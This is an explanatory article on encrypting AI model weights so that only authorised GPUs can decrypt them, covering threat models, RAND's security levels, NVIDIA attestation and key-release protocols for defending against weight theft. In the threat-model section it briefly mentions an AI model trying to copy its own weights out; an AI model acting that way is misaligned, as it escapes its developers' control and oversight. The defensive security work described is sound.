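# Encrypting AI model weights so that only chosen GPUs can decrypt them

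## What it means to encrypt weights for particular GPUs

A trained AI model is a long list of numbers, called weights, computed during training and stored in one or more files. A GPU (graphics processing unit) is the most common kind of accelerator, a chip that does the model's arithmetic. Encrypting the weights for particular GPUs means scrambling the files so that only chips the model's owner has authorised can turn them back into usable numbers. A thief who copied the encrypted files from a disk or a backup couldn't use them to run the model. Chip makers already sell parts of such a scheme, but nobody yet sells a complete one as strong as its advocates want.

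### Why a copy of the file is enough

The largest models of 2025 had between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Pattern Labs, a security company, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, put the reported cost of producing these numbers through training at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. By comparison, it put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

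According to RAND, a thief who has the weights also needs computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, meaning the order and layout of the calculations. The thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. The owner's monitoring and usage limits run on the owner's servers, so they don't apply to the stolen copy.

Weights are a file, which their owner can encrypt. The know-how behind a model is harder to protect because, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out, it is spread across source code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

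### Why ordinary encryption stops short

Companies already encrypt disks and network connections, and RAND expects this of even the least protected model. But a processor cannot do ordinary multiplication on encrypted numbers, so the server must decrypt the weights before it can run the model, which leaves them readable in its memory. The key is usually in memory too. Disk encryption protects the weights from someone who steals a drive, but an intruder with administrator rights on the running server can read whatever the server reads.

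Other valuable secrets avoid this problem by staying offline. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) compares model weights with the root keys of certificate authorities, the bodies that vouch for websites' identities. These authorities can disconnect their root keys from the internet permanently, split them among several people and guard them physically. Cryptocurrency holders do something similar with "cold wallets". But a model kept offline would lose nearly all of its usefulness. Secure chips can protect keys online, but they perform only a limited set of operations and can't run a large model.

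OpenAI therefore proposed moving the protection into the accelerator, and listed three properties that GPUs could acquire:

- A GPU could give cryptographic evidence that it is authentic and that nobody has tampered with it.
- Weights could stay encrypted until the moment of loading onto the GPU, so that a break-in on the host server or the storage system would not expose them.
- Each GPU could have a unique cryptographic identity, so that a model owner could encrypt weights for specific GPUs or groups of GPUs, and users could encrypt their prompts for the GPUs that serve them.

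This was the first of six measures in the post, which also included network isolation and guarded data centres. OpenAI called the technology "still nascent", noted that the equivalent protections on ordinary processors had had vulnerabilities, and wrote that success was "far from given".

### The cryptography in one small example

Suppose a model has three weights, 12, 7 and 30. The owner picks a secret number, 8, called the data key, adds it to each weight, and stores 20, 15 and 38. Subtracting 8 recovers the weights. This is symmetric encryption, in which the same key encrypts and decrypts. Real systems use a proper cipher instead of addition and a random 256-bit number instead of 8, but the principle is the same. Symmetric encryption is fast enough for terabyte-sized files.

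Now the owner must get the 8 to a GPU without showing it to anyone on the way. Public-key encryption solves this with a pair of keys. The GPU's public key, which anyone may know, is the pair of numbers 33 and 3. Its private key, 7, never leaves the chip. To encrypt a number, the owner raises it to the power 3 and keeps the remainder after division by 33. Here 8³ is 512, which leaves 17, so the owner sends 17. The GPU raises 17 to the power 7, divides by 33, and finds a remainder of 8. It subtracts 8 from each stored number and has the weights. (Anyone who notices that 33 is 3 × 11 can work out the private key. Real keys of this type use numbers hundreds of digits long, which nobody knows how to factor in reasonable time.)

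Encrypting the data key under another key is called wrapping. It lets the owner encrypt the model only once and wrap the data key separately for each GPU, so a thousand GPUs need one encrypted file and a thousand small wrapped keys.

The owner has no reason yet to believe that 33 and 3 belong to a GPU, since anyone can make up such a pair on a laptop. The chip's manufacturer can provide evidence with a digital signature, which is a number it computes from the message "this public key belongs to this chip" using its own private key. Anybody can check the signature with the manufacturer's public key, but only someone with the private key could have produced it. Every proof about the device ultimately depends on hardware and a key that the owner has to trust without further proof, called the root of trust. In a GPU, this typically involves a secret fixed in the silicon during manufacture.

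A genuine chip can still run a malicious program, such as one that decrypts the weights and writes them to a disk. To rule this out, the chip computes and signs a short fingerprint of the software loaded on it. The owner checks this signed report, called an attestation, against a list of approved software before releasing the data key.

An attestation is of little use if somebody can read or alter the program's memory afterwards. The program therefore runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of a processor or machine. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, even the operating system cannot access a TEE's memory, debugging tools do not work inside it, and the TEE can produce the attestation itself. Protecting data this way while a processor works on it is called confidential computing.

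### Computing without decrypting

These protections are needed because the weights must be readable somewhere. Homomorphic encryption would remove that need by allowing computation on encrypted numbers, as the toy key can illustrate. It encrypts 2 as 8 and 4 as 31. Someone who sees only the encrypted numbers can multiply them to get 8 × 31 = 248, then divide by 33 and keep the remainder, 17. That is the encryption of 8, the product of 2 and 4.

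The toy scheme can multiply but cannot add, and a neural network needs both. Schemes that do both exist, but each operation takes far more computation, and a large model performs billions of operations for every token. In June 2025 Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged the approach too immature for the scale and speed that running AI models requires, and they treated full decryption as unavoidable. Even with faster hardware, the simplest version of the idea would still need somebody who holds the model owner's key to decrypt every answer, because the answers also come out encrypted under that key.

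### Three claims inside one phrase

"Only authorised GPUs can decrypt the weights" can mean at least three things, and they stop different thefts.

Encrypting weights for particular GPUs can mean that only a genuine GPU can decrypt them. The owner, or a server acting for the owner, releases the data key to any chip whose public key the manufacturer has signed. This stops a thief who has the encrypted file and tries to decrypt it on ordinary computers or with software that imitates a GPU, but not one who rents a genuine GPU.

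A stricter reading is that only a GPU running approved software can decrypt the weights. A thief then cannot use the rented GPU to extract them, because the extraction program is not on the approved list, and an administrator cannot extract them by attaching a debugger. But the thief can still load the encrypted file and the approved software onto a genuine GPU and use the model there without seeing the weights, unless the software restricts who can use it.

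Security also depends heavily on what code the owner approves. RAND gives the example of code that reads out a single weight by its position. The code looks harmless, but an engineer can run it repeatedly to extract the whole model. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of theft, in which each step is permitted, a composition attack, and reports that current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent it.

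Finally, the phrase can mean that only these named GPUs can decrypt the weights, because the owner has wrapped the data key for those chips and no others. A thief who copies the encrypted file can't decrypt it on other GPUs, even genuine ones running approved software. But naming the chips doesn't alone protect the weights from the people who run those chips, since they could load an extraction program on one of them.

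OpenAI's proposal needs all three. Its wording also shifts from chips to people when it refers to GPUs "belonging to authorized parties". A chip's key contains no information about who currently owns the chip, so a stolen GPU stays authorised until somebody removes it from the list.

### Who is protected from whom

Running a model usually involves three parties. The model owner trained the model and wants its weights kept secret. The operator runs the machines, and may be a cloud company or a customer with its own data centre. The user sends prompts and wants them kept private too. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's threat model, each party treats the others as possible attackers, and an attacker may control every machine and network outside the TEE.

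Encrypting weights for particular GPUs protects them from an outside intruder who breaks into a server or storage system, as OpenAI hoped, because the intruder finds only an encrypted file. Protecting them from insiders is harder. An employee who can change the rules for releasing the data key can decrypt the weights without attacking a chip. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a thief who uses a stolen administrator account at a cloud provider to make one small edit to the access policy, which lets the thief decrypt the weights through the normal process. Thiergart and colleagues also consider an unusual insider, an AI model that tries to copy itself out.

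Unlike most intruders, the operator has the hardware and can open the case and attach probes. Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial confidential computing for accelerators does not claim to protect against such physical attacks. For the most capable attacker, a state, they assume an effort comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of published work, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

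### RAND's five security levels

RAND turned this range of attackers into a scale that much of the later work uses. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main demands for protecting the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Encryption in storage and over untrusted networks |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making an opportunistic or moderate effort | Stronger encryption, with the keys in a key management system |
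| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Confidential computing, and hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, or sealed devices built for machine learning |

RAND introduces confidential computing at SL4, with several conditions. The TEE must resist physical attack, which GPU TEEs did not do in 2024. It may run only audited, signed code specified in advance, and that code may output only the model's response. The key that encrypts the weights must be generated inside the TEE and stay there. A strict reading of this last condition rules out the toy example above, in which the owner chose the key and sent it to the chip. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read it strictly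 and conclude that at SL4 and SL5 the key management system itself must run inside the TEE, which they describe as difficult to engineer.

SL5 is stricter. For deployed models, RAND expects a device similar to a hardware security module, which is a sealed device that uses keys without ever releasing them. This device would hold the weights as well as the keys, and its hardware would allow the model to be run and fine-tuned (trained a little further) but not exported. In 2024, RAND knew of no such device and considered SL5 unachievable at the time.

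The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about much of what the top levels require, and some doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. But they overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the strategic next step and that it was achievable in the near term, though not ready for production in mid-2024.

By March 2026 the gap had narrowed. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They ask for accelerators that have an identity built in at the factory, block the host computer from accessing their memory whatever software it runs, decrypt data only internally, and encrypt it again before it leaves. They judge that NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs fall short because memory isolation and code checking still depend on a TEE in the server's main processor. New security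 features take years to appear in chips, so they advise AI companies to press chip makers for them while the next chips are still being designed.

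## How a GPU gets its own cryptographic identity

In the small example above, the owner needed evidence that the public key (33, 3) belonged to a real GPU. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs can supply such evidence. The process begins with a secret that the factory puts into the silicon and ends with a signed report that the owner compares with values NVIDIA has published.

The best-documented case is NVIDIA's H100, a GPU from the Hopper generation, which preceded Blackwell and Rubin, but NVIDIA leaves much of its design unspecified. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) pieces the design together from driver code, patents and experiments on H100s, and is the source for most of what follows about that chip.

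### A secret in the silicon and a certificate for it

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a private key into the chip's fuses, tiny elements that can be set only once. Each chip has a different key, and only SEC2, a small security processor on the GPU, can read it. NVIDIA says Blackwell GPUs similarly have a private signing key, fused at manufacture, that never reaches software, firmware or the host server.

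NVIDIA then issues a certificate for the key, which is a file with the signed statement that the matching public key belongs to this chip. An H100's proof uses a chain of five:

- The attestation certificate covers the key that signs the GPU's reports. The chip signs this certificate itself, with its fused key.
- The device identity certificate covers the fused key and is unique to the chip. NVIDIA's provisioning authority signs it.
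- The provisioner, model and root certificates lead from that authority up to NVIDIA's root key.

The GPU supplies the two lowest certificates in the chain, and its driver supplies the others. A malicious driver could supply a false root, so the program that checks the chain uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate instead.

If factory equipment generates a secret and writes it into a chip, anyone who copied the secret before it reached the chip could imitate the chip. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2022) describes an experimental design that avoids this for Graphcore's IPU, another type of AI accelerator. The researchers assumed that an attacker might control the whole manufacturing process after the chip design was finished. In their design, a security chip on the IPU's board generates a random secret the first time it starts,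 stores it, and permanently blocks later software from reading it. Graphcore would collect and certify the corresponding public key without ever learning the secret.

### Measured boot

The fused key identifies the chip but does not show whether an attacker has replaced its firmware, the low-level software that runs on several small processors inside the GPU.

NVIDIA's first defence is secure boot, in which the GPU runs only firmware signed by NVIDIA. According to *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), the V100 authenticated its firmware, the T4 also encrypted it, the Ampere generation added a separate microcontroller to check it, and Hopper was the first generation to support confidential computing.

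On the H100, each boot stage checks the next one before starting it. Permanent code in the chip checks the firmware of the first security processor, as does the separate microcontroller on boards that have one. That processor checks a small loader, which checks the main firmware that manages the GPU. Some of the handover happens inside the chip, where Gu and colleagues couldn't observe it. NVIDIA's material is also inconsistent about which processor produces the attestation. A conference talk gives it as the first security processor, while the patents give it as SEC2. This makes little difference to the model owner, who has to trust both.

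A signature doesn't show which version of a component is running, and an old version with a known flaw may still have a valid one. Measured boot therefore records a measurement of each component as it loads. A measurement is a fixed-length number computed from the component's contents, and changing a single bit of those contents produces a completely different number. The H100 mixes some of these measurements with its fused secret to derive an attestation key. The fused key signs the attestation key's certificate, and the attestation key signs the reports.

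### What the report contains and how the owner checks it

An H100's attestation report contains 64 measurement records and a block of data that identifies the driver and firmware versions. A program called a verifier requests and checks it, often from inside the confidential virtual machine (CVM), the protected virtual machine on the server's main processor that uses the GPU. A log that clauverjat (2024), in *Output of nvtrust/guest_tools/attestation_sdk/tests/SmallCombinedTest.py*, posted from a run of NVIDIA's software shows the checks. In simplified form they are:

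1. The verifier sends the GPU a number to include in the signed report. If the number is fresh, nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
2. It checks the certificate chain, and asks an NVIDIA online service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.
3. It checks that the firmware fingerprint in the certificates matches the one in the report, and that the report's signature and number are correct.
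4. It downloads NVIDIA's reference measurements for the installed driver and for the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the card, and checks NVIDIA's signature on them.
5. It compares the GPU's measurements with the reference values. A single mismatch fails the GPU.

The "driver" measurement may not cover the driver itself. A developer who posted *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* on NVIDIA's forum reported loading a modified driver module and still passing the check. Nobody has confirmed the report, but a plausible explanation is that the check measures GPU firmware that NVIDIA packages with the driver. The GPU can measure firmware it receives, but it has no obvious way to measure a driver running on the CPU. If so, the owner needs a separate attestation from the CVM to cover the driver.

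For a scheme that names particular GPUs, the important fields are the ones that distinguish one chip from another of the same model. In the raw evidence, the device identity certificate does this. The verifier also converts its findings into a list of results called claims, described in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*. The main ones that bear on identity are these:

| Field | What it identifies |
|---|---|
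| `ueid` (universal entity ID) | The individual device |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-uuid` (`x-nv-gpu-uuid` from the local verifier) | The individual GPU, but NVIDIA lists it only in version 1 of the claims, not in versions 2 and 3 |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-switch-pdis` (optional) | The GPU's physical connections to the switches that link it with other GPUs |
| `hwmodel` | The model of GPU |
| `oemid` | The manufacturer |
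| `eat_nonce` | This particular request, not a chip |

None of the checks in the log compares the chip with a list of chips the owner has approved. Any genuine H100 with the expected firmware could get the log's final result, "GPU Attested Successfully". An owner who wants only chosen GPUs to decrypt the weights must add that comparison, for example by checking `ueid` against a list before releasing the data key.

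NVIDIA documents the raw reports of some neighbouring hardware field by field. For the ConnectX-8 network card, *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists a device-unique identifier (the ECID) and a fingerprint of the individual card's hardware configuration. The reference file omits both, presumably because no single value could be correct for every card. The card's report also includes firmware fingerprints that appear in two of the card's certificates, so a verifier can compare them.

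NVIDIA's *NVLink6 ASIC Measurements* describes the same match between a firmware fingerprint and a certificate for the Rubin generation's switch chip. This suggests that NVIDIA has kept the layered design in Rubin, although the GPU's own report could have different fields.

### The fused key signs but does not decrypt

OpenAI proposed encrypting weights for specific GPUs, which requires each GPU to have a key that can decrypt them. NVIDIA, however, describes the fused key as a signing key. Its documentation for switch systems likewise defines a device's identity as a private key that signs measurements, and those systems use ECDSA, an algorithm that can produce signatures but can't encrypt. A model's owner can therefore verify a message from such a device but can't use its identity key to send it a secret.

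In the process NVIDIA describes for Blackwell, the owner checks reports from the GPU and the server's main processor, then sends the model's decryption key to the CVM on the main processor. The GPU later receives the weights over a connection protected by temporary session keys. The owner therefore uses the GPU's identity to help decide whether to release the decryption key, but the GPU's permanent key never decrypts the weights.

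A device with a signing key can still receive encrypted data if it generates a new key pair and signs the public key. For example, a GPU might pick the public key 85 and 3 and the private key 43, and include 85 and 3 in its signed report. The owner checks the signature and encrypts the data key, 8, as before. 8³ is 512, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 85. The GPU uses its private key to turn the 2 back into 8, and can then delete the private key. Without the signature, an attacker on the network could substitute their own public key.

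The Graphcore design does this with Diffie–Hellman key exchange. Two parties each publish a number made from a fresh secret, then combine their own secret with the other's number to compute the same shared key. The report covers the device's number and firmware, and the job it is about to run. After checking the report, the model owner computes the shared key and uses it to encrypt the model's keys. The owner makes the exchange with the accelerator's own security chip, so the server's main processor never needs the keys.

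### What a permanent decryption key would change

A manufacturer could instead give each chip a permanent decryption key alongside its signing key. The model's owner could then wrap the data key for a chip without contacting the chip, as in the first toy example, and send the encrypted model to a data centre with no internet connection.

If someone extracted the chip's decryption key, they could unwrap every data key ever wrapped for that chip, including ones they had recorded years earlier. A thief who extracts a signing key can impersonate the chip from then on, but can't decrypt past exchanges whose temporary keys the chip has deleted.

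A permanent key would also work with any firmware the chip was running, unless the hardware prevented it. The owner of the weights would get no up-to-date report on the chip before it decrypted them. Once the operator had both the encrypted file and the wrapped key, removing the chip from the list of approved chips would do little to prevent decryption.

### Keys that change with the firmware

Deriving the key from both the chip's secret and the firmware's measurement partly addresses the risk from changed firmware. In a toy version, the secret is 37, the measurement is 12, and the key is the remainder when their product is divided by 101, which is 40. If someone alters the firmware so that its measurement becomes 13, the key becomes 77, and anything encrypted under 40 stays unreadable. Real systems use a one-way function, so that knowing the key doesn't reveal the secret.

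This is the principle of DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), an industry standard. The Graphcore design uses a variant of it to derive three key pairs:

| Key | Derived from | Changes when |
|---|---|---|
| Card identity key | The device secret alone | Never |
| Platform identity key | The device secret and the second-stage bootloader | The bootloader changes |
| Attestation key | The device secret, the bootloader and the main security firmware | Either of them changes |

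The permanent first-stage code erases its working copies of the secret before it starts the next program. Each stage passes on only what the next one needs, so a break-in at a later stage doesn't expose the secret or other firmware's keys.

Updates then become awkward because Graphcore doesn't know the device secret, so it can't calculate a chip's new platform identity key and certify it in advance. Vaswani and colleagues instead use the card identity key to sign a certificate for the new key. A malicious bootloader could therefore use the card identity key to certify a false measurement. The main defence is that the chip runs only bootloaders that Graphcore has signed. The engineers could also move key generation into the permanent code, but that would complicate code that nobody can ever correct.

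Huawei researchers and a co-author from ETH Zurich applied a related idea to Huawei's Ascend 910A in *ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024). In their prototype, which modifies the chip's firmware, the accelerator derives temporary keys from its fused root key and the firmware measurement. The model owner uses these to agree on a shared key with the accelerator, encrypts the weights with it, and sends them through a host computer that need not be trusted. The accelerator decrypts the weights only after it has cut off the host's access to the part of its memory that holds them. This is close to what OpenAI asked for. The design treats the cloud provider as a possible attacker, but it assumes that the provider runs the key infrastructure that owners use to recognise genuine chips. A dishonest provider might therefore vouch for a fake chip unless the owner also checked Huawei's signature.

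A decryption key derived in this way would tie the weights to one chip and one firmware version without a live exchange. The owner would have to wrap the data key again after every firmware update. Reinstalling old firmware would restore the old key, so the chip would also need to reject versions with known flaws.

### Identity from physical variation

All these designs store a secret somewhere. A physically unclonable function (PUF) instead derives one from tiny manufacturing differences between chips of the same design. For example, when a memory chip powers up, each cell settles at 0 or 1 before any program writes to it. Many cells usually settle at the same value each time, and the pattern differs from chip to chip. A chip can turn this pattern into a key when it starts and erase the key afterwards, so no key is stored while the power is off.

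Some cells in the pattern change between one start and the next, and a key with even one wrong bit is useless. A fuzzy extractor therefore uses stored correction data to recover the same key each time. A PUF still needs a manufacturer's certificate, because a stranger can't otherwise tell which pattern belongs to a genuine chip.

*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work which found that the shared memory in NVIDIA GPUs behaves like a physical unclonable function (PUF), though it isn't advertised as one. The paper suggests that choosing different memory cells could tie an AI model to a family of chips, a single chip model or one individual chip.

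### Locking a model to a type of hardware

The PUF is one of several methods the same paper explores for tying a model to hardware cheaply, without special security circuits. The paper calls methods that encrypt or scramble the weights "hard" locks. A program measures some property of the chip, turns it into a fingerprint, and uses that as the key.

One such fingerprint is the number of clock cycles a GPU takes to add numbers repeatedly. It identifies a type of chip at best. The RTX 3090 and the RTX A6000, which use the same chip, both gave the value 4b85a. The measurement is also at most 20 bits long, which allows about a million possible keys. At one guess per second, a thief could try them all in 12 days.

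To make each guess at the key take more work, Clifford and colleagues transform the weights so that a wrong key produces numbers that look like plausible weights. A thief must then run the model on test data to check each guess. In tests on ResNet18, a small image classifier, this significantly increased the work needed to guess the key. They expect a larger effect with bigger models, and consider a lock based on a memory PUF infeasible to reverse-engineer.

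"Soft" locks leave the weights readable but train the model to fail in formats that suit other hardware. Some chips save time by skipping weights that are zero, for example, so developers "prune" a model by setting its least important weights to zero. For a model f, the training minimises

L(f at the authorised pruning level) + λ × (ε − L(f at the unauthorised level))²

where L measures the model's errors, ε is a high target for those errors, and λ sets the weight of the second term. The first term rewards accuracy in the authorised format, and the second pushes errors in the other format towards ε.

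In one test, a locked ResNet18 kept its 93% accuracy at sorting images into ten classes, but its accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing, after a quarter of its weights were pruned. A lock between two 8-bit number formats failed. It cut accuracy on authorised hardware to about 47%, and switching formats lowered it by only another 6 percentage points.

Thieves have ways around a soft lock. Retraining a ResNet model whose lock targeted 50% pruning recovered most of its accuracy in about five passes through the data, although models locked at lower levels didn't fully recover. Adding random noise to the weights, which takes much less computation, also worked in some cases. A thief can also imitate the authorised hardware in software. This roughly halved the speed of OPT-2.7B, a language model with 2.7 billion weights, so a thief could compensate with about twice as many GPUs.

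Clifford and colleagues present the locks as a supplement to encryption. They aim to make unauthorised use "inconvenient" and state that none of the methods provides security on its own. They also assume that the thief has no physical access to the authorised hardware. For frontier weights, doubling a thief's running costs is a small obstacle compared with the training costs the thief has avoided.

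### Support differs between chip makers

Clifford and colleagues also compared ten accelerators in 2024 and listed only NVIDIA's H100 and H200 as having a trusted execution environment. Around the start of 2026, *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a wider survey of public documentation by the blogger elsiejang1, found on-chip confidential computing only in NVIDIA's GPUs. The table combines that survey with the chip-specific sources, and manufacturers may have added features since.

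| Chip | What the evidence shows | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper and Blackwell | Fused signing key, signed reports and on-chip isolation, in products | Gu and colleagues, 2026; NVIDIA |
| AMD Instinct GPUs | Can join a CVM through an encrypted, authenticated link, but the GPU has no protected environment of its own | elsiejang1, early 2026 |
| Google TPU | The seventh generation has a root of trust and secure boot, but no confidential computing on the chip | elsiejang1, early 2026 |
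| AWS Trainium | AWS can attest a server's software before anyone decrypts the weights, but the accelerator lacks an equivalent of NVIDIA's protection | elsiejang1, early 2026 |
| Huawei Ascend 910A | Fused root key, and keys tied to the firmware, in a research prototype | Dhar and colleagues, 2024 |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | Unknown | OpenAI (2026), June |

At a workshop in October 2025, a Google representative confirmed the absence reported in the TPU entry, so the entry doesn't rest on documentation alone. The survey judged both TPUs and Trainium mainly by whether the chip encrypts its memory. This test is imperfect because, as elsiejang1 also notes, the H100 protects its memory by blocking access instead of encrypting it. For encrypting weights to particular chips, it matters more whether an outside owner can verify a chip's identity and firmware. A root of trust inside a TPU could support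 that, but only if Google let customers obtain and check signed reports from it.

OpenAI designed Jalapeño, its first accelerator, with Broadcom and plans to deploy it by the end of 2026. The announcement covers the chip's speed, power use and nine-month development, but not device identity, attestation or encrypted weights. The chip may still have these features, since OpenAI asked for them in 2024 and, as the designer, could have specified them itself.

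These differences matter because AI companies now run their models on several kinds of chip. Anthropic uses Trainium, TPUs and NVIDIA GPUs, and OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to add AMD and Broadcom hardware to its NVIDIA fleet. A thief needs only one readable copy of the weights, so if the same model runs on both a well-protected GPU and an accelerator whose memory the operator can read, the thief will choose the accelerator. A company can keep its most sensitive models on chips that can prove their identity and firmware, but elsiejang1 expects this to become harder as fleets grow more varied.

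## How the decryption key reaches an authorised GPU

A model owner encrypts the weights once, in advance, and stores the data key with a key-release service, a server that sends the key to machines that can prove what they are. On NVIDIA hardware, as described above, the key usually goes to the CVM rather than the GPU itself.

### Encrypting a one-terabyte model

The small example above added 8 to every weight, so a thief could learn the difference between any two weights without knowing the key. The stored numbers 20 and 38 differ by 18, as do the original weights, 12 and 30.

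AES-GCM, a widely used cipher, avoids this by combining each 16-byte block of the file with a different secret number, called a pad:

pad *i* = AES(data key, nonce, *i*)

stored block *i* = block *i* ⊕ pad *i*

Here *i* counts the blocks, the nonce is a number the owner uses only once with that key, and ⊕ is a form of addition on bits that undoes itself when repeated.

The counter has only 32 bits, so after about 4.3 billion blocks it would return to its starting value and the pads would repeat, which would bring back the flaw in the toy example. At 16 bytes per block, that happens after 64 GiB. The exact limit is two blocks lower, at 2³⁶ − 32 bytes, or 68,719,476,704.

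A one-terabyte model has 10¹² bytes, which is 14.55 times the limit, so the owner must split the file into at least 15 pieces and use a new nonce for each. (A tebibyte, 2⁴⁰ bytes, needs 17 pieces, because the two missing blocks make 16 pieces slightly too small to hold it.) Two pieces encrypted with the same nonce would have identical pads, and an attacker could also forge altered pieces.

AES-GCM computes a short check value, called a tag, for each piece. If anyone changes the encrypted piece, the tag no longer matches. The server has to process the whole piece before it can check the tag, and it shouldn't use any decrypted numbers until then. With pieces of nearly 64 GiB, it would have to hold a lot of unchecked data.

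Real formats therefore encrypt each tensor separately. A tensor is a table of weights that the model uses in one step of its calculation. A table of 16,384 by 16,384 weights, at two bytes per weight, takes 512 MiB, and a one-terabyte model would contain about 1,900 tables of that size. The server can check and load one tensor at a time, or work on several at once. Where several GPUs share a model, the server can decrypt each GPU's part without decrypting the rest. If the owner later retrains a few tensors, they need to re-encrypt only those.

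Once the file is split, a valid tag shows that a piece is intact but not that it's the right piece. An operator who controls the storage could swap two tensors of the same shape, or put back a tensor from an older version of the model. The owner can prevent this by including the tensor's name and the model's version when calculating the tag.

The tags also save time at startup. *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, notes that weight files can exceed 100 GB and would take too long to fingerprint as the machine starts. It therefore recommends fingerprinting only the code at that point and checking the weights' tags during decryption. Anyone with the data key can also make valid tags, so the draft separately calls for the model's publisher to sign a list of the model's files.

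### One release, step by step

Suppose the owner has encrypted the weights *W* with the data key *K*. The service holds another key, *M*, which wraps *K*. The core of the exchange below comes from a 2025 paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, and NVIDIA's designs add the evidence from the GPU.

1. The owner computes *C* = Encrypt(*K*, *W*) and *B* = Wrap(*M*, *K*), stores both files, and gives the service a policy that states who may have *K*.
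2. The operator starts the approved CVM with a GPU attached, and the CVM asks the service for the key.
3. The service sends the CVM a fresh random number, *n*.
4. The CVM creates a temporary key pair, with public key *p* and private key *s*. The server's processor signs a report on the CVM: *R*₁ = Sign(processor's key; *n*, fingerprint of *p*, measurements of the CVM).
5. The GPU signs its own report: *R*₂ = Sign(GPU's key; *n*, measurements of the GPU).
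6. The CVM sends *R*₁, *R*₂, *p* and *B* to the service.
7. The service checks both reports against the policy. If they pass, it unwraps *B* to get *K* and returns Encrypt(*p*, *K*).
8. The CVM uses *s* to recover *K*, decrypts *C* tensor by tensor, and sends the weights to the GPU.

In the numbers used earlier, *K* is 8, *p* is the pair 85 and 3, and the service returns 2 in step 7.

The owner can store *C* and *B* almost anywhere, because both are useless without *M* or *K*. According to NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle*, the encrypted weights can be included in the software image, stored on an encrypted disk, or downloaded from a service after the machine starts.

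### What goes wrong without each part

The fresh number *n* stops an operator from saving a good report and presenting it again a year later, when somebody may have found a flaw in the software it describes. Without *n*, the temporary key would still limit the damage, because the service would encrypt its answer to the old *p* and the operator would need the matching *s* to read it. But an operator who had used the flaw to copy *s* out of the old CVM could read the answer.

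Without measurements, the service couldn't tell the approved program from one that copies out the key. The measurements must also cover the program that will use the key. *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes how Confidential AI, a cloud company, found that they didn't in its version of Kubernetes, a system that distributes programs across a cluster of servers. The processor's report covered the whole server as it was at startup, before the programs arrived. Two different programs on the same server therefore had the same report, and either could have collected the other's key.

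The processor can sign extra data supplied while the machine is running, so the report can include an identifier for the individual program. Confidential AI also withholds the key from an approved program if someone has started it with different settings. NVIDIA's Kubernetes design gives each pod, a small group of programs that run together, its own confidential virtual machine (CVM), so pods do not share a report.

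The fingerprint of *p* matters because all of the CVM's traffic passes through a host computer that the operator controls. Without the fingerprint, the operator could forward the two genuine reports but replace *p* with their own public key, then decrypt the service's answer. The service refuses to answer if the public key it receives doesn't match the fingerprint in the signed report.

### Why both chips must report

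The weights first become readable in the CVM, which a check of the GPU alone would miss. Intel's Trust Authority service can verify the GPU alone or together with the processor, and Intel describes the combined check as more secure. The GPU's protected environment relies on the processor's protected environment to establish trust in the GPU and to manage the data that passes between the two. A report from the processor alone doesn't show that the GPU is genuine or has its protections switched on, unless the approved software in the CVM checks this itself.

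Putting *n* in both reports proves that they are recent, but not that the two chips are in the same server. The service has to rely on the measured software in the CVM to request the report from the GPU that the CVM will use. If an attacker can forge the processor's report, the service can no longer trust that software, and it could accept a report from a GPU in another machine.

Sending the data key directly to the GPU would remove the need to trust the CVM with it. Corvex (2026), a cloud company, says that in its Secure Model Weights product the temporary private key never exists outside the GPU's protected memory, and the readable weights never enter the server's main memory. These claims come from a press release about an early version, and an owner would need evidence for them from the hardware. An H100 copies any nonce it receives into its report, so a fingerprint of *p* there wouldn't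 prove that the GPU holds *s*.

Corvex also protects the handover with ML-KEM, a public-key method designed to resist quantum computers. An operator can record the answer in step 7 and keep it for decades. If a future computer could then work out *s* from *p*, the operator could recover the data key from the recording.

### Who decides what counts as approved

A service that compares measurements is only as reliable as its list of approved values. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say the program in the protected environment should be a general loader that can decrypt and run many different models. It should contain no secrets, because anyone can reverse-engineer the program file. The model owner, the operator and the users can then all inspect its source code.

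They also need to know that the measured program came from that source code. If the operator builds the program, the owner can't be sure it has no hidden function for copying out the weights. The paper's first solution is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file. One party publishes the program, and the others compile it themselves and compare the results. Where that isn't possible, specialists can use analysis tools to compare the compiled program with its source, which takes more judgement.

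NVIDIA applies the exchange to companies that want to run another firm's secret model in their own data centre. It has published two reference architectures for this, one for virtual machines and one for Kubernetes, both last updated in June 2026. A reference architecture is a detailed plan for combining existing products, so the parts are available, but somebody still has to assemble and test them.

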